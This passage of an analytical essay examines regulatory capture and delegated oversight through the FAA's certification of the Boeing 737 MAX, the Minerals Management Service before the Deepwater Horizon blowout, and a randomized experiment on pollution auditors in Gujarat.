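One slow pilot is weak evidence, but the assumption that the result contradicted was not well supported either. FAA guidance presumed that pilots would recognise a runaway stabilizer and respond within about four seconds, and JATR could find no studies that justified this. A Senate Commerce Committee investigation completed in December 2020 describes an informal test in which a whistleblower put three crews in a simulator of the previous 737 model. They took seven, nine and eleven seconds to identify the problem, all longer than the guidance presumed. The test doesn't reproduce the accidents, because the simulator did not include MCAS and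 all three crews recovered the aircraft. If Boeing had told the FAA about its own result in 2012, someone there might have questioned the four-second assumption.

The second episode concerned how to describe MCAS. In May 2013, Boeing employees discussed the risk that regulators would treat it as a new function, which could mean "greater certification and training impact." They decided to keep calling it MCAS inside the company but to present it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, Speed Trim. They asked a designee, who agreed that this was acceptable.

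Boeing told the committee in 2020 that its employees had repeatedly disclosed MCAS to the FAA by name and had described it as new. The committee accepts that Boeing did not hide the existence of MCAS and that MCAS was technically part of Speed Trim. But according to the minutes of the 2013 meeting, the wording was meant to avoid extra work and cost. A designee acting for the FAA should have seen that as a reason to object.

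In the third episode, a designee did notice a problem. On a test flight in June 2016, MCAS kept undoing a pilot's attempts to trim the aircraft, which means setting the stabilizer so that the nose stays where the pilot wants it. The designee, a Boeing engineer, asked for a closer look. The engineer had also asked in December 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In the discussion after the flight, a colleague wrote, incorrectly, that MCAS would shut down immediately if the sensor data were faulty. Participants in a June 22 meeting concluded that there was "no real requirement violation" and that false readings did not call for a redesign. Boeing later explained that its experts and pilots had expected crews to manage the problem with well-understood techniques.

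Together, the engineer's two questions nearly described both crashes. In the previous section's made-up example, *q* was the chance that a designee both catches a hazard and reports it. The engineer at Boeing caught the hazard, but the company dealt with it internally instead of reporting it to the FAA. A test with planted flaws would have overrated Boeing's designees if it had measured only what they noticed, and not what reached the FAA.

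In the fourth episode, in 2017, a designee learned that the light meant to warn pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed did not work on most MAX aircraft. The designee did not tell the FAA, and Boeing kept delivering aircraft without telling its customers. The light was not classed as critical to safety, but the aircraft's certificate required it to work. Unlike in the other episodes, the aircraft did not match the design that the FAA had approved.

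The House Committee points out several times that no specific rule required designees to report their concerns to the FAA. I think this is its most important finding about delegation. A designee's job was to decide whether a design complied with the regulations, so a concern that fell short of a violation was outside that job. After the first crash, the FAA reviewed the certification of MCAS and, in a draft report, found gaps in what Boeing had told it but no "noncompliances."

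Such a rule would have had drawbacks. If 1,500 designees had been required to report every doubt, the FAA's two dozen engineers would soon have been unable to read all the reports, and the agency had adopted ODA partly to avoid such inquiries. Some filter was unavoidable, but it was a mistake to let the company that wanted the certificate operate it.

### What the staff surveys can support

In November 2016, at the height of the MAX's certification, Boeing surveyed its designees about pressure from the company. Of those who replied, 39% perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29% were worried about what would happen to them if they reported it. The House Committee's summary of findings says the 39% had "experienced" such pressure, a stronger claim than its detailed account supports. The percentages also exclude designees who did not reply, and those under pressure may have been more eager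 than others to answer, or more afraid to. Two former leaders of the MAX programme told the committee that they had known about the survey but did not consider undue pressure a significant issue.

The 29% seems more troubling than the 39%. Pressure need not do much harm if people feel able to report it, and those 29% of respondents had doubts about doing so.

The FAA's survey ran from October 2019 to February 2020. The MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, sent it to all 7,147 people in the agency's aviation safety organisation, and 1,814 replied. Of those, 43% said the FAA did not delegate certification work appropriately. Among aircraft certification staff, 54% said this, and 56% thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions.

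Three-quarters of the staff didn't respond, so these figures are weak evidence about the FAA as a whole. The 43% is about 780 people. The share of all staff who objected to delegation could be anywhere from 11%, if everyone who ignored the survey was content with it, to 86%, if they were all unhappy. The true share is presumably somewhere in the middle, but there is no way to estimate it more closely from the survey. The survey was also taken while the MAX was grounded and Congress was holding hearings, so some people may have been repeating what they had read about their own agency.

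About 71% of respondents said that their immediate manager supported safety, and 69% were comfortable raising concerns, but 49% said that they did not report concerns because nobody would address them. These answers are compatible if FAA employees kept quiet mainly because they thought reporting was futile, rather than because they were afraid. One employee's comment about industry, from MITRE's 25 focus groups, fits this explanation: "They just keep going up the chain until they get the answers they want."

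### Where the investigators disagreed

The main investigations agree on most of the facts but differ over what to call them. The House Committee calls the FAA's failure "the pernicious result of regulatory capture." The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found that the FAA and Boeing had "followed the established certification process," but also that the FAA had significantly misunderstood MCAS and did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of it until after the first crash. The same audit found that the structure of Boeing's ODA unit did not ensure that designees were independent enough.

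These conclusions are compatible. If officials followed the process and still misunderstood the most dangerous system on the aircraft, the process was inadequate. Boeing and the FAA both insist that the aircraft complied with the regulations, and the House Committee draws the same conclusion from that. The Inspector General's finding is more relevant to the theory of drift, which predicts that people will mostly be following procedure when things go wrong.

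JATR put more weight on staffing and communication. It thought that the FAA might have too few experienced engineers in its Boeing office, and that information about MCAS had reached the agency in fragments that went to disconnected groups. JATR believed that if the FAA's technical staff had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have demanded an issue paper, a formal document on how an unusual feature will meet the rules. Writing it would probably have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots use to raise the nose. Boeing and the FAA dealt with 88 issue papers on the MAX, and none was specifically about MCAS. JATR's account does not depend on regulatory capture. It should be read with some caution because the FAA commissioned the panel and had members on it, though the panel was quite critical of the agency.

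The House Committee's best evidence for capture comes from cases in which FAA managers overruled their own experts. One case involved the MAX's rudder cable, which fragments can cut if an engine breaks apart. A similar failure led to a 1989 crash in Iowa that killed 112 people. In 1997 the FAA warned Boeing that new engines on the 737 would prompt a new review, but in 2016 FAA managers offered Boeing a way to show compliance without changing the design. At least six FAA specialists refused to agree, and an expert panel and a review board supported them. The responsible manager decided that the FAA had followed its rules and procedures, although the committee counted at least 18 FAA officials who had recommended otherwise.

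In the other case, Boeing removed copper foil that protected the fuel tanks in the 787's wings from lightning, and built about 40 sets of wings without it before the FAA approved the change. The FAA's Boeing office rejected the change on February 22, 2019. Boeing appealed, and FAA managers reversed the decision a week later. One FAA official told committee staff that building the wings first was a way to game the system, since Boeing could then argue that a refusal would cost it millions of dollars. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, replied that manufacturers can build whatever they like at their own financial risk, as long as they don't deliver it without approval.

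The rudder cable and foil cases weaken the idea that delegation was the FAA's whole problem. FAA engineers had done the checking and were overruled by their managers, so doing more of it in-house would not have helped. Managers are entitled to overrule their staff, however, and neither case had anything to do with the crashes. The Senate Commerce Committee, whose 2020 investigation drew on 57 whistleblowers, reported similar complaints from inspectors who oversaw airlines, but it could not determine how far such problems had contributed to the certification of the MAX.

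Delegation may have mattered more with the 787's batteries. Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer, testified that a colleague had proposed enclosing them in a steel container in case of fire. Managers did not support the idea and left the matter to Boeing's ODA unit, which decided that the batteries complied without one. In January 2013 batteries on two 787s failed, with fire and smoke, and the FAA grounded the 787. It required a steel container before letting the planes fly again.

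Another explanation is the scope of the review, rather than who carried it out. The FAA certified the MAX as a new version of an aircraft it had first approved in 1967, so the review concentrated on what had changed. JATR thought this process handled individual changes well, but dealt poorly with how changes worked together and how pilots would react. The Department of Transportation OIG also criticised the FAA's guidance on adding new technology to existing models. A committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation asked a wide range of experts whether certifying the MAX as a new aircraft would have made it safer, and all of them said no. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX called that "utterly incorrect". If the engineer is right, the review could have been too narrow even if the FAA's own staff had done all of it.

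### The conspiracy charge

The MAX is an awkward example of capture without a conspirator, because prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States. Flymag's *Boeing Avoids Trial as Texas Judge Dismisses MAX Felony Case* summarises the allegation as misleading federal regulators about aspects of MCAS. Boeing at first avoided prosecution through an agreement with the Justice Department. The Texas Lawbook quotes the judge in the case, Reed O'Connor, as saying that in this agreement Boeing's chief executive and chief legal officer signed a confession "admitting to all the elements of the conspiracy charge."

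Families of the people who died fought the agreement in court. Boeing pleaded not guilty at an arraignment in January 2023, according to the Justice Department's case history, *United States v. Boeing Company*. The company never stood trial. In 2025 the government made a new deal and asked O'Connor to dismiss the charge, which he did on November 6. Boeing agreed to pay or invest another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation for the families and safety measures, Fortune (2025) reported.

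O'Connor called the government's argument that a trial would be risky "unserious," given the confession. He also thought the deal failed to secure the accountability needed to keep passengers safe. But he ruled that he could not block a dismissal merely because he disagreed about the public interest, and he found that the government had not acted in bad faith, Michigan Public (2025) reported. A federal appeals court upheld his decision on March 31, 2026, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Boeing remains safe from prosecution as long as it keeps to the agreement, ch-aviation notes.

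The agreement lets Boeing choose its own compliance consultant instead of requiring an independent monitor. This is also delegated oversight, which is an odd remedy for a company that had admitted to deceiving its regulator.

The case against Boeing therefore produced an admission but no verdict. Companies sometimes sign admissions to avoid the expense and risk of a trial, so such an admission is weaker evidence than a conviction. Even so, it makes it hard to argue that nobody intended to mislead anyone about the MAX. The case was "without a conspirator" only in the narrow sense that nobody needed to plant an agent at the FAA, because Boeing's own employees already acted on the FAA's behalf.

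### What deception explains and what delegation explains

Deception explains some of the FAA's decisions well. According to the Inspector General, Boeing presented MCAS in early briefings as a change to Speed Trim that would activate only in limited conditions, so FAA engineers did not give it special attention. Hours after Boeing's managers approved the redesign in 2016, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the flight manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign. The House Committee could not establish whether the pilot knew about it, so even this episode may have resulted from bad communication within Boeing rather than deception.

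But deception can't be the full explanation, because some people at the FAA knew. Boeing says it told the agency many times that MCAS now worked at low speeds. FAA test pilots took part in tests of the new version but did not tell the offices responsible for pilot training and for overseeing Boeing. So Boeing can't be said to have hidden the change from the FAA as a whole, although it could still have misled the officials who needed to know.

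The ten-second test and the engineer's two questions look less like deception, and they fit the pattern of drift better than any other part of the case. Boeing's engineers discussed them fairly freely by email and in meetings. The MAX's chief engineer told the committee that he first heard of the ten-second result while preparing for his interview with its staff. If that is true, he can't have decided to conceal it. The FAA did not hear about these matters because the people who were supposed to watch Boeing on its behalf had no duty to report them and no easy way to do so.

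Explaining the 2013 plan to play down MCAS requires both intent and delegated oversight. Boeing's employees wanted to avoid scrutiny, and the designee they asked to approve the plan was a colleague. Under the older system, they might have had to persuade someone who answered to the FAA. That person might also have agreed, since the description was technically correct, but could at least have asked a contact at the agency.

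The FAA probably would not have caught the problem by holding on to the two safety analyses for another few months with the same documents. It still held both when Boeing redesigned MCAS in March 2016, and it kept them for at least another eight months. But Boeing had failed to update the certification plans and some of the safety documents to describe the change. When the FAA reviewed the case after the first crash, it concluded that an independent reviewer could not have understood the full system from the safety assessment alone.

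JATR suggests that delegation also did damage less directly. It thought the FAA engineers who reviewed the MAX might have lacked the technical insight to judge Boeing's work "due to lack of involvement." Engineers learn how an aircraft works partly by doing routine checks and talking to its designers. Delegating the routine checks would have deprived the FAA's engineers of that source of knowledge and made them worse at the checks they kept. If so, the number of items a regulator retains overstates how much control it has. In 2015 the FAA still retained the stabilizer analysis, but its engineers may already have known too little about the aircraft to ask what would happen if a sensor failed.

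## Accident investigations: the Minerals Management Service and Deepwater Horizon

When BP's supervisors on the Deepwater Horizon judged the pressure test at the Macondo well, no government official was going to repeat that safety check. MMS had no equivalent of the FAA's ODA programme and had never appointed BP's employees to act on its behalf. But over nearly three decades, the offshore industry had taken on much of the work of deciding what was safe, through technical standards, voluntary programmes and gaps in the rules.

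### One agency with three jobs

James Watt, President Reagan's interior secretary, created the Minerals Management Service in 1982. The agency leased seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the proceeds, and regulated safety on the rigs and platforms. By 2010 it had about 1,600 employees, according to Carrigan's *Reform in Real Time*.

The presidentially appointed National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill concluded that this arrangement gave MMS a financial incentive to promote drilling. The *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011), written by the commission's investigating lawyers, argues that revenue growth came to depend on riskier deepwater drilling, but oversight did not become more sophisticated to match. Presidents also wanted more drilling, and in 2001 George W. Bush ordered federal agencies to speed up energy projects.

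The agency had very few people to review wells. About 600 employees ran its operations in the Gulf of Mexico, and about a fifth of them worked in its five district offices. The New Orleans district, which covered Macondo, handled 25% to 30% of all permit applications in the Gulf and had one engineer to review them. That engineer dealt with several hundred a year, or more than one every working day. BP submitted more than ten for Macondo alone.

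MMS also did little to learn from past incidents. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council note that the agency's last analysis of offshore incidents covered the year 2000. Rasmussen's point about control systems applies here, because an agency that has stopped analysing accidents and near misses has poor information about how close the industry is to another accident.

### How industry standards became law

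A regulator can adopt a private standard by naming it in a regulation, and companies then have to follow it as if the government had written it. The Minerals Management Service explained in its *Update of Revised and Reaffirmed Documents Incorporated by Reference* (2010) that such material has the "force and effect of law" and that it held companies accountable for complying. By then the federal offshore rules included nearly 100 standards from the API, the industry's trade association.

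MMS published that update on April 28, 2010, eight days after the explosion. It brought in 21 revised editions of documents the agency had already adopted, and 17 documents that their publishers had reaffirmed without changes. About a week later, MMS completed a rule on controlling undersea pressures, again using the API's wording. According to *How Oil Regulator's Partnership With Industry Led To Failure*, a digest from the Society of Environmental Journalists, the agency had received two favourable comments from the public, one from an industry group and the other from BP.

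Regulators have good reasons to use industry standards. The industry has more expertise than they do, and duplicate rules waste everyone's time. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which took over the safety work of the Minerals Management Service (MMS) in 2011, keeps a record of one attempt to remove duplicate rules. The consultancy West Hou compared four American Petroleum Institute (API) documents with MMS requirements and checked 20 recent rig assessments for compliance. It advised MMS to cut rules that duplicated the API's and to adopt three of the documents by reference. It also advised MMS to keep some of its own rules on blowout preventers, the stacks of valves that can seal a well at the seabed, because the API documents did not cover the same requirements.

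That advice was sensible, and it would be hard to call anyone involved a conspirator. But a regulator that repeatedly follows such advice will employ fewer people who know how to write technical rules, which will give it a stronger reason to adopt the industry's next standard.

A regulator that relies on industry standards also has to wait for the industry to write them. In August 2000, MMS raised a concern about cement with a new API working group. Oil and gas were escaping through the space around the casing, the steel pipe that lines a well. Of 34 incidents between 1992 and 2002 in which crews lost control of offshore wells in federal waters, 19 involved such leaks during cementing. The API document that reports this figure is dated May 2010, almost ten years after MMS raised the concern and a month after the blowout. An earlier document might not have saved the Deepwater Horizon, since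 the oil and gas at Macondo appear to have come up inside the casing instead of around it. Still, MMS had the power to write a rule about the danger it had identified, and it asked the industry to work out what to do instead.

BSEE still works this way. In its 2026 rule on industry standards, published in the Federal Register, it explains that it takes part in reviewing the standards and may ask for a new one after an incident. This gives the regulator some influence over the text, although much depends on whether its staff know enough to argue with the other participants.

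The API's guide to safety management, by contrast, stayed voluntary until October 2010, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016). So at the time of the blowout, the rules covered many pieces of equipment in detail, but none required a company to consider how its decisions about a well might together make the well dangerous.

### A standard that nobody checked

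Adopting a standard does little good if inspectors do not enforce it. MMS rules required companies to follow an API document that called for taking blowout preventers apart and inspecting them every three to five years. Parts of the Deepwater Horizon's preventer were last certified in December 2000. BP's own auditors noticed in September 2009 that several components were overdue.

An MMS inspector visited the rig on April 1, 2010, less than three weeks before the explosion, and did not mention the problem. Inspectors worked from a checklist they regarded as comprehensive, but it did not cover the problem. The commission's lawyers thought the inspector may simply not have looked.

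A shortage of inspectors does not fully explain this case. The inspector was on the rig, the rule was in force, and BP had written down the facts. Someone at MMS would have had to read the API document closely enough to turn its requirements into checklist questions. Agencies forget their own rules too, but MMS staff might have been more likely to remember the requirement if MMS had written it.

### What the permit engineer reviewed

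MMS required companies to submit a chart of the pressures they expected underground, but its staff did not review the data, let alone compare it with data from nearby wells. They rarely questioned statements in applications. In several cases, officials noticed that a feature of the Macondo design might carry a risk, or that an alternative might have advantages, but did not suggest a change. They said their role was to check compliance with specific rules. One feared being held responsible if a design he had recommended went wrong.

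The rules on cement were general, and MMS staff told the commission's lawyers that they routinely enforced only one. It required the cement around the lowest casing to reach at least 500 feet above any layer containing oil or gas. BP's applications gave the height of the cement but not the height of the top layer, which made the rule hard to check. MMS also approved three applications from April 2010 that stated a volume of cement equal to 26 barrels. BP planned to pump 60, and 26 would have fallen far short of what the rule required.

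The wrong figure was a clerical error with no effect on the well, but the engineer had approved a plan that broke the one cement rule the office tried to enforce. Almost anyone reviewing several hundred applications a year would miss things, so the approval is better evidence of overwork than of sympathy with the industry.

MMS gave the more important approval on April 16. BP planned to leave the well sealed until another rig could return to produce oil from it, and MMS rules required a cement plug no more than 1,000 feet below the seabed. BP asked to put the plug at 3,000 feet, explaining in 40 words that it wanted to avoid damaging the place where it would later fit a lockdown sleeve, a device that holds the casing down. MMS agreed in less than 90 minutes.

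The rules allowed such exceptions if the alternative was at least as safe. The official who granted this one had spoken to BP and thought it would be good to fit the sleeve early, but he admitted he had no training or expertise in how companies fit one. He was relying on BP to explain why its request was safe. The deeper plug also meant the crew would replace more of the heavy mud in the well with seawater before setting the plug, with only the cement at the bottom to hold back the oil and gas. Neither the rules nor the officials addressed that risk.

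On March 10, MMS refused to let BP delay a test of the blowout preventer, although BP had a plausible technical reason for asking. The staff could say no when a request plainly conflicted with a specific rule.

### The negative-pressure test

The weight of drilling mud holds back the oil and gas around a deep well. Seawater is lighter, so once the crew at Macondo had replaced enough mud with seawater, the well would be safe only if the cement at the bottom held. The crew had already carried out two other kinds of pressure test, and the well passed both, but neither tested that cement. Only a negative-pressure test could do so. It recreates the reduced pressure while the crew can still control the well:

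1. The crew pumps seawater down the drill pipe and pushes mud up out of part of the well. At Macondo, the seawater had to reach 8,367 feet below sea level.
2. The crew closes a seal around the pipe in the blowout preventer, so that the mud above it no longer presses on the well below.
3. The crew opens the pipe at the rig and lets fluid out until the flow stops and the pressure falls to zero.
4. The crew closes the pipe and watches the gauge. If the pressure rises, oil or gas is probably leaking into the well.

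On the afternoon of April 20, the crew let the pressure out three times, and it rose again each time, reaching 1,400 pounds per square inch after the third attempt. All the companies now agree that the well failed the test.

The crew then ran a second test on the kill line, a separate pipe into the well, partly because BP had told MMS in its April 16 application that it would use that line. This time the pressure stayed at zero for 30 minutes, while the drill pipe still showed 1,400 psi. A sealed well could not have produced both readings. Experienced crew members employed by Transocean, the rig's owner, suggested that mud above the closed seal was raising the drill pipe reading. BP's supervisors accepted this theory, which the commission's lawyers later called implausible on its face, and declared the test a success. The crew went on replacing mud with seawater, and the well blew out that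 night.

No federal rule required crews to run a negative-pressure test before leaving a well, or explained how to run one. The commission's lawyers considered this the most notable gap in the regulations, because the companies and other experts they consulted all agreed that a well like Macondo needed the test.

BP ran the test anyway, so a rule that only required one would have changed nothing. A rule that defined a pass might have helped, because no reasonable definition would have allowed an unexplained reading of 1,400. BP's instructions for the test also kept changing. BSEE's *Negative Test Protocols* gathers at least six documents in which BP set out the test between April 12 and April 20. MMS approved the April 16 version, and BP issued at least three more after that. The commission's lawyers found no sign that BP had formally assessed the risks of its changes to the wider procedure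 for leaving the well. As with Rasmussen's ferry, several of those changes might have made sense on their own, but together they left the bottom cement as the only physical barrier.

It is less clear that a government inspector on the rig would have caught the mistake. The commission's lawyers wrote that "just putting more inspectors on the Deepwater Horizon would not have prevented this blowout." An inspector with no criteria to apply would probably have asked the crew what the reading meant and heard the same theory. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council were more hopeful about requiring a regulator to review the result before work could continue. The two views are compatible if the reviewer is trained to interpret the data without relying on the crew. BP already had a conference room in Houston with monitors that displayed data from the rig, but it had no policy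 requiring anyone to watch them. The commission's lawyers thought that having someone on shore also check the data would clearly have helped during the test.

The supervisors who judged the test worked for BP, whose well was at least 38 days behind schedule and had cost more than $142 million against an original estimate of $96 million. BP was paying about $533,000 a day for the rig. Almost all of BP's staff denied that the delay and expense affected their decisions. The commission's lawyers thought it reasonable to infer some effect, "conscious or unconscious," because so many of the choices that raised the risk also saved time. That inference is plausible for the choices as a whole, but it can't establish what the supervisors were thinking when they looked at the gauge.

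After the blowout, an interim rule made the test compulsory. The rule did not specify how to run or interpret the test, so companies still set their own procedures and criteria for success, but they had to send these to the regulator in advance and keep the results for inspection. BSEE's *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations on the Outer Continental Shelf* (2012) limited the requirement to wells with a blowout preventer on the seabed or a similar suspension system. This narrower rule still covers wells like Macondo. It isn't necessarily a weaker safeguard, because some wells stay under enough pressure to hold back oil and gas even if their cement fails.

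### What the National Commission concluded

The commission placed the immediate blame on BP, Transocean and Halliburton, the contractor that supplied the cement, but it also blamed the government. KUNC's *Oil Spill Commission Regulators Were Outmatched* (2011) reported that Bob Graham, the commission's co-chair, said regulators were "consistently outmatched" and the Interior Department lacked the expertise to enforce its rules effectively.

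In its final report, the National Commission argued that MMS should not bear the government's share of the blame alone. Industry, members of Congress and several administrations had resisted tighter rules and larger budgets, or failed to support them. The failure was therefore partly a political choice, which counts against the idea that MMS simply grew weak unnoticed.

The commission was harshest about the American Petroleum Institute (API). Its final report, quoted in ThinkProgress' *Spill Commission*, called the API's ability to set reliable safety standards "compromised by its role as the industry's principal lobbyist." Safer operations can cost more, and the commission found that the API regularly opposed rules that regulators believed would improve safety. The API favoured rules that gave companies more freedom from government oversight.

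An organisation that both lobbies and writes industry standards can oppose a government rule by pointing to a standard that already covers the subject, and it decides how demanding that standard is. The engineers on its standards committees may be conscientious and never speak to the lobbyists. But their companies have to pay for whatever they recommend, and a little caution about costs is enough for a standard to end up requiring only what most companies already do.

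Erik Milito, an API director, responded on the day the report came out, accusing the commission of "casting doubt on an entire industry based on its review of a single incident" (Van Ryan, 2011, *Presidential Commission Fails to Recognize Safety Improvements*). The API also said the industry had already acted to improve safety. Milito had a point about the single incident, since many deepwater wells had been drilled under the same rules and standards without a disaster.

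But the commission had other evidence. According to the law review article by Weaver, workers in offshore oil and gas operations in US waters died at more than four times the European rate per hour worked from 2004 to 2009. The commission thought the most likely explanation was that the systems of regulation differed. Graham and Reilly added that the United States had the highest reported death rate among its international peers but the lowest reported injury rate, which suggests that companies were failing to report many injuries, since injuries are easier to leave out than deaths. These figures support the claim that US oversight was weak, but they are less informative about blowouts, because a company can be good at preventing falls and bad at controlling wells, or the reverse.

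The agency that replaced MMS was less critical of the government. Its investigators put nearly all the blame on the companies, and its head, Michael Bromwich, told Congress that the disaster was not a governmental failure. But the American Geosciences Institute reported that he also said the number of inspectors was "nowhere near where we need to be." The investigation found that MMS had lacked comprehensive rules on deepwater drilling, and that better rules might have made the blowout less likely. An agency investigating its own predecessor has some reason to focus on the companies, so its admissions deserve more weight than its overall verdict.

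### Gifts and misconduct

Many people first heard of MMS because of a scandal. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in July 2010, the chairman, Edolphus Towns, said the spill followed "a long history of regulatory and ethical failures." He grouped the regulatory and ethical failures together, but the two may have had little to do with each other.

The Interior Department's Inspector General published the best-known findings in September 2008. They concerned a programme, run from an office near Denver, that took the government's royalties as oil and gas instead of cash, then sold them. Nearly a third of its staff had accepted gifts from oil companies, and some had used drugs or had sexual relationships with people from the industry. These employees had no part in inspecting rigs or approving wells.

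In May 2010, a month after the blowout, the Inspector General reported on the Lake Charles district office in Louisiana. This case was more relevant to the spill because the employees were offshore inspectors. Some had accepted hunting and fishing trips, meals and tickets to sports events from companies they regulated, mostly before 2007. One had inspected a company's platforms while negotiating for a job there. Carrigan answers the corruption theory by saying that the misconduct largely took place in the separate unit that collected revenue, which is a good reply to the 2008 findings but not to the 2010 ones.

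Neither office oversaw the Macondo well. The New Orleans district approved BP's permits, and the National Commission's lawyers found no evidence that ethical lapses played any role in causing the blowout. The lawyers had interviewed MMS staff about the relevant decisions, so the lack of such findings is some evidence that ethical lapses played no role. The approvals also have more ordinary explanations, such as one engineer's workload and a lack of training.

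The Lake Charles findings may still reflect the culture that inspectors worked in. The Ecological Society of America reported that Elizabeth Birnbaum, who directed MMS until May 2010, thought part of the problem was that many regulators lived in the same communities as the people they regulated. She proposed rotating inspectors between posts. Her explanation is close to Kwak's idea of influence through relationships. An inspector whose neighbours work on the platforms may find it awkward to shut one down, even if nobody has offered gifts such as fishing trips.

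The agency's directors also had links to the industry. Danielle Brian of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Congress that the current and past presidents of the National Ocean Industries Association, an offshore trade group, were former MMS directors, according to Common Dreams (2010). She warned that splitting up the agency would not work unless Congress also dealt with this revolving door and with the agency's dependence on industry. A director's later job at a trade group does not prove that the director favoured the industry while in office, but others at the agency can see from it which jobs may be open to them later.

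### Was it capture?

The historian Tyler Priest told the commission that "agency capture" explains little about what went wrong at MMS. Priest had written a book on Shell's search for offshore oil and knew the agency well. A note to Priest in *The Ties that Bind MMS and Big Oil* discloses that he also sat, unpaid, on one of the agency's scientific advisory committees. He did not excuse MMS, though that connection might have made him sympathetic to it. The Ecological Society of America quotes him as saying that in leasing to BP, MMS had accepted a plan to "explore first and ask questions later, but then stop asking." MMS could have stopped asking questions without anyone in the industry having arranged it.

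In "Captured by Disaster?", a chapter in Carpenter and Moss's book on capture, Carrigan argues that the conflicting mandates Congress set for MMS explain more than industry control does. In *Reform in Real Time*, he describes a long shift in political and public opinion toward producing more oil and gas, at the expense of safety and the environment. The spill interrupted that shift only briefly. Even before BP capped the well, attention was returning to encouraging exploration to hold down energy prices.

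If Carrigan is right, MMS was doing roughly what elected politicians wanted. Quick permits and light rules benefited oil companies, but they also benefited a Congress that wanted revenue and voters who wanted cheap fuel. Carpenter suggests using statutes to define the public interest, but Graham and Reilly explain that the law let the interior secretary choose the balance between environmental protection and development. Because Congress didn't set that balance itself, it is hard to show that MMS departed from the public interest as the statute defined it.

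This objection is convincing against the claim that oil companies controlled the agency as a whole. It explains the small budgets, and probably the pressure to approve permits quickly. It is less convincing about the technical rules. Few voters or members of Congress can have had an opinion on negative-pressure tests, and nobody had to choose between cheap fuel and a written definition of a passing result, since the test took only a few hours on a well that cost more than $142 million. Politicians had left MMS too weak to write many of its own rules, but the API largely supplied the contents of the rules it adopted.

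Carrigan's explanation also needs a link between revenue collection and safety decisions. The revenue staff worked in a separate unit in Colorado, so they could hardly have pressured the permit engineer in New Orleans. The conflict between revenue and safety would have had to influence decisions through the agency's leaders, its budget and the expectations of Congress, and splitting the agency in two would not remove those pressures.

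The API's campaigns against new rules are the best evidence of capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, since they were deliberate attempts to keep government oversight light. But the API could sincerely have believed that companies understood safety better than officials did, so it would be hard to prove that it knowingly pushed policy against the public interest. The failures closest to the well look more like a lack of resources combined with drift, in which rules stay the same while an industry moves into deeper water. MMS applied most of its rules uniformly to wells of any depth. Its staff routinely granted exemptions, mainly from requirements for testing blowout preventers, so that deepwater drilling could fit within the rules.

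The FAA let people paid by Boeing take over checks it had once made itself. MMS had never made the most important check at Macondo and relied on the industry to decide whether and how to do it. In both cases, company employees had evidence of the danger, and no rule required them to show it to the regulator. Boeing's designees at least had a formal duty to act for the government, but BP's supervisors answered only to BP.

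## Statistics and experiments on checkers who depend on those they check

Accident reports, like most theories of drift, start from failures, so they can't show how often delegation fails. The reports on the 737 MAX would read much the same whether one in ten of the FAA's designees did poor work or one in ten thousand. Investigators also couldn't compare the MAX with an identical plane checked by the FAA's own staff, because there wasn't one.

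To measure how often dependent checkers are wrong, researchers need many ordinary cases and an independent result to compare with the checker's. Factory pollution and bank loans offer both. Someone else can remeasure a factory's pollution, and a borrower whom a bank rated safe either repays or defaults.

### Measuring pollution twice

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, ordered heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors. An auditor visited each plant three times a year, measured its pollution, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. The scheme had sensible safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed a false report could lose its certificate.

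*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how the audit system worked in practice. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Auditors could charge so little only by skipping some measurements. Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plant owners had gone to court to end the audits, arguing that the regulator did nothing with them.

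The researchers and the regulator then ran an experiment on 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat, in 2009 and 2010. A random draw put 233 of the plants under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules changed four things:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
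3. Staff from engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees an audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise back-checks at plants under the old rules. About 56% of readings there met the legal limits, but auditors had reported a figure 29 percentage points higher. Under the new rules this gap shrank by 23 points, or 81%, so auditors overstated compliance by about five points.

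The false readings tended to fall just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. For dust from boiler chimneys, auditors under the old rules placed 73% of plants in a narrow band there, but back-checks placed only 19% in that band and 59% above the limit. If the plants had been aiming to come in just under the limit, or if a captured regulator had set it where they could just meet it, the back-checks would have clustered in the band too. The practice continued under the new rules, with auditors placing 39% of plants in that band when the true figure was about 14%.

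Roughly three in ten plants filed no report in a given year, and they may have differed from the rest. When the researchers adjusted for this, the new rules still reduced false reports of compliance by 19 percentage points.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, so the researchers could compare each firm with itself. Under the new rules, these firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the limit. A more honest set of auditors therefore cannot explain the improvement. Lessig's account of institutional corruption predicts this, since it attributes corruption to what people depend on rather than to their character.

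Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator reserving severe penalties mainly for extreme violations, which meant that truthful reports put pressure mainly on the worst polluters. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit.

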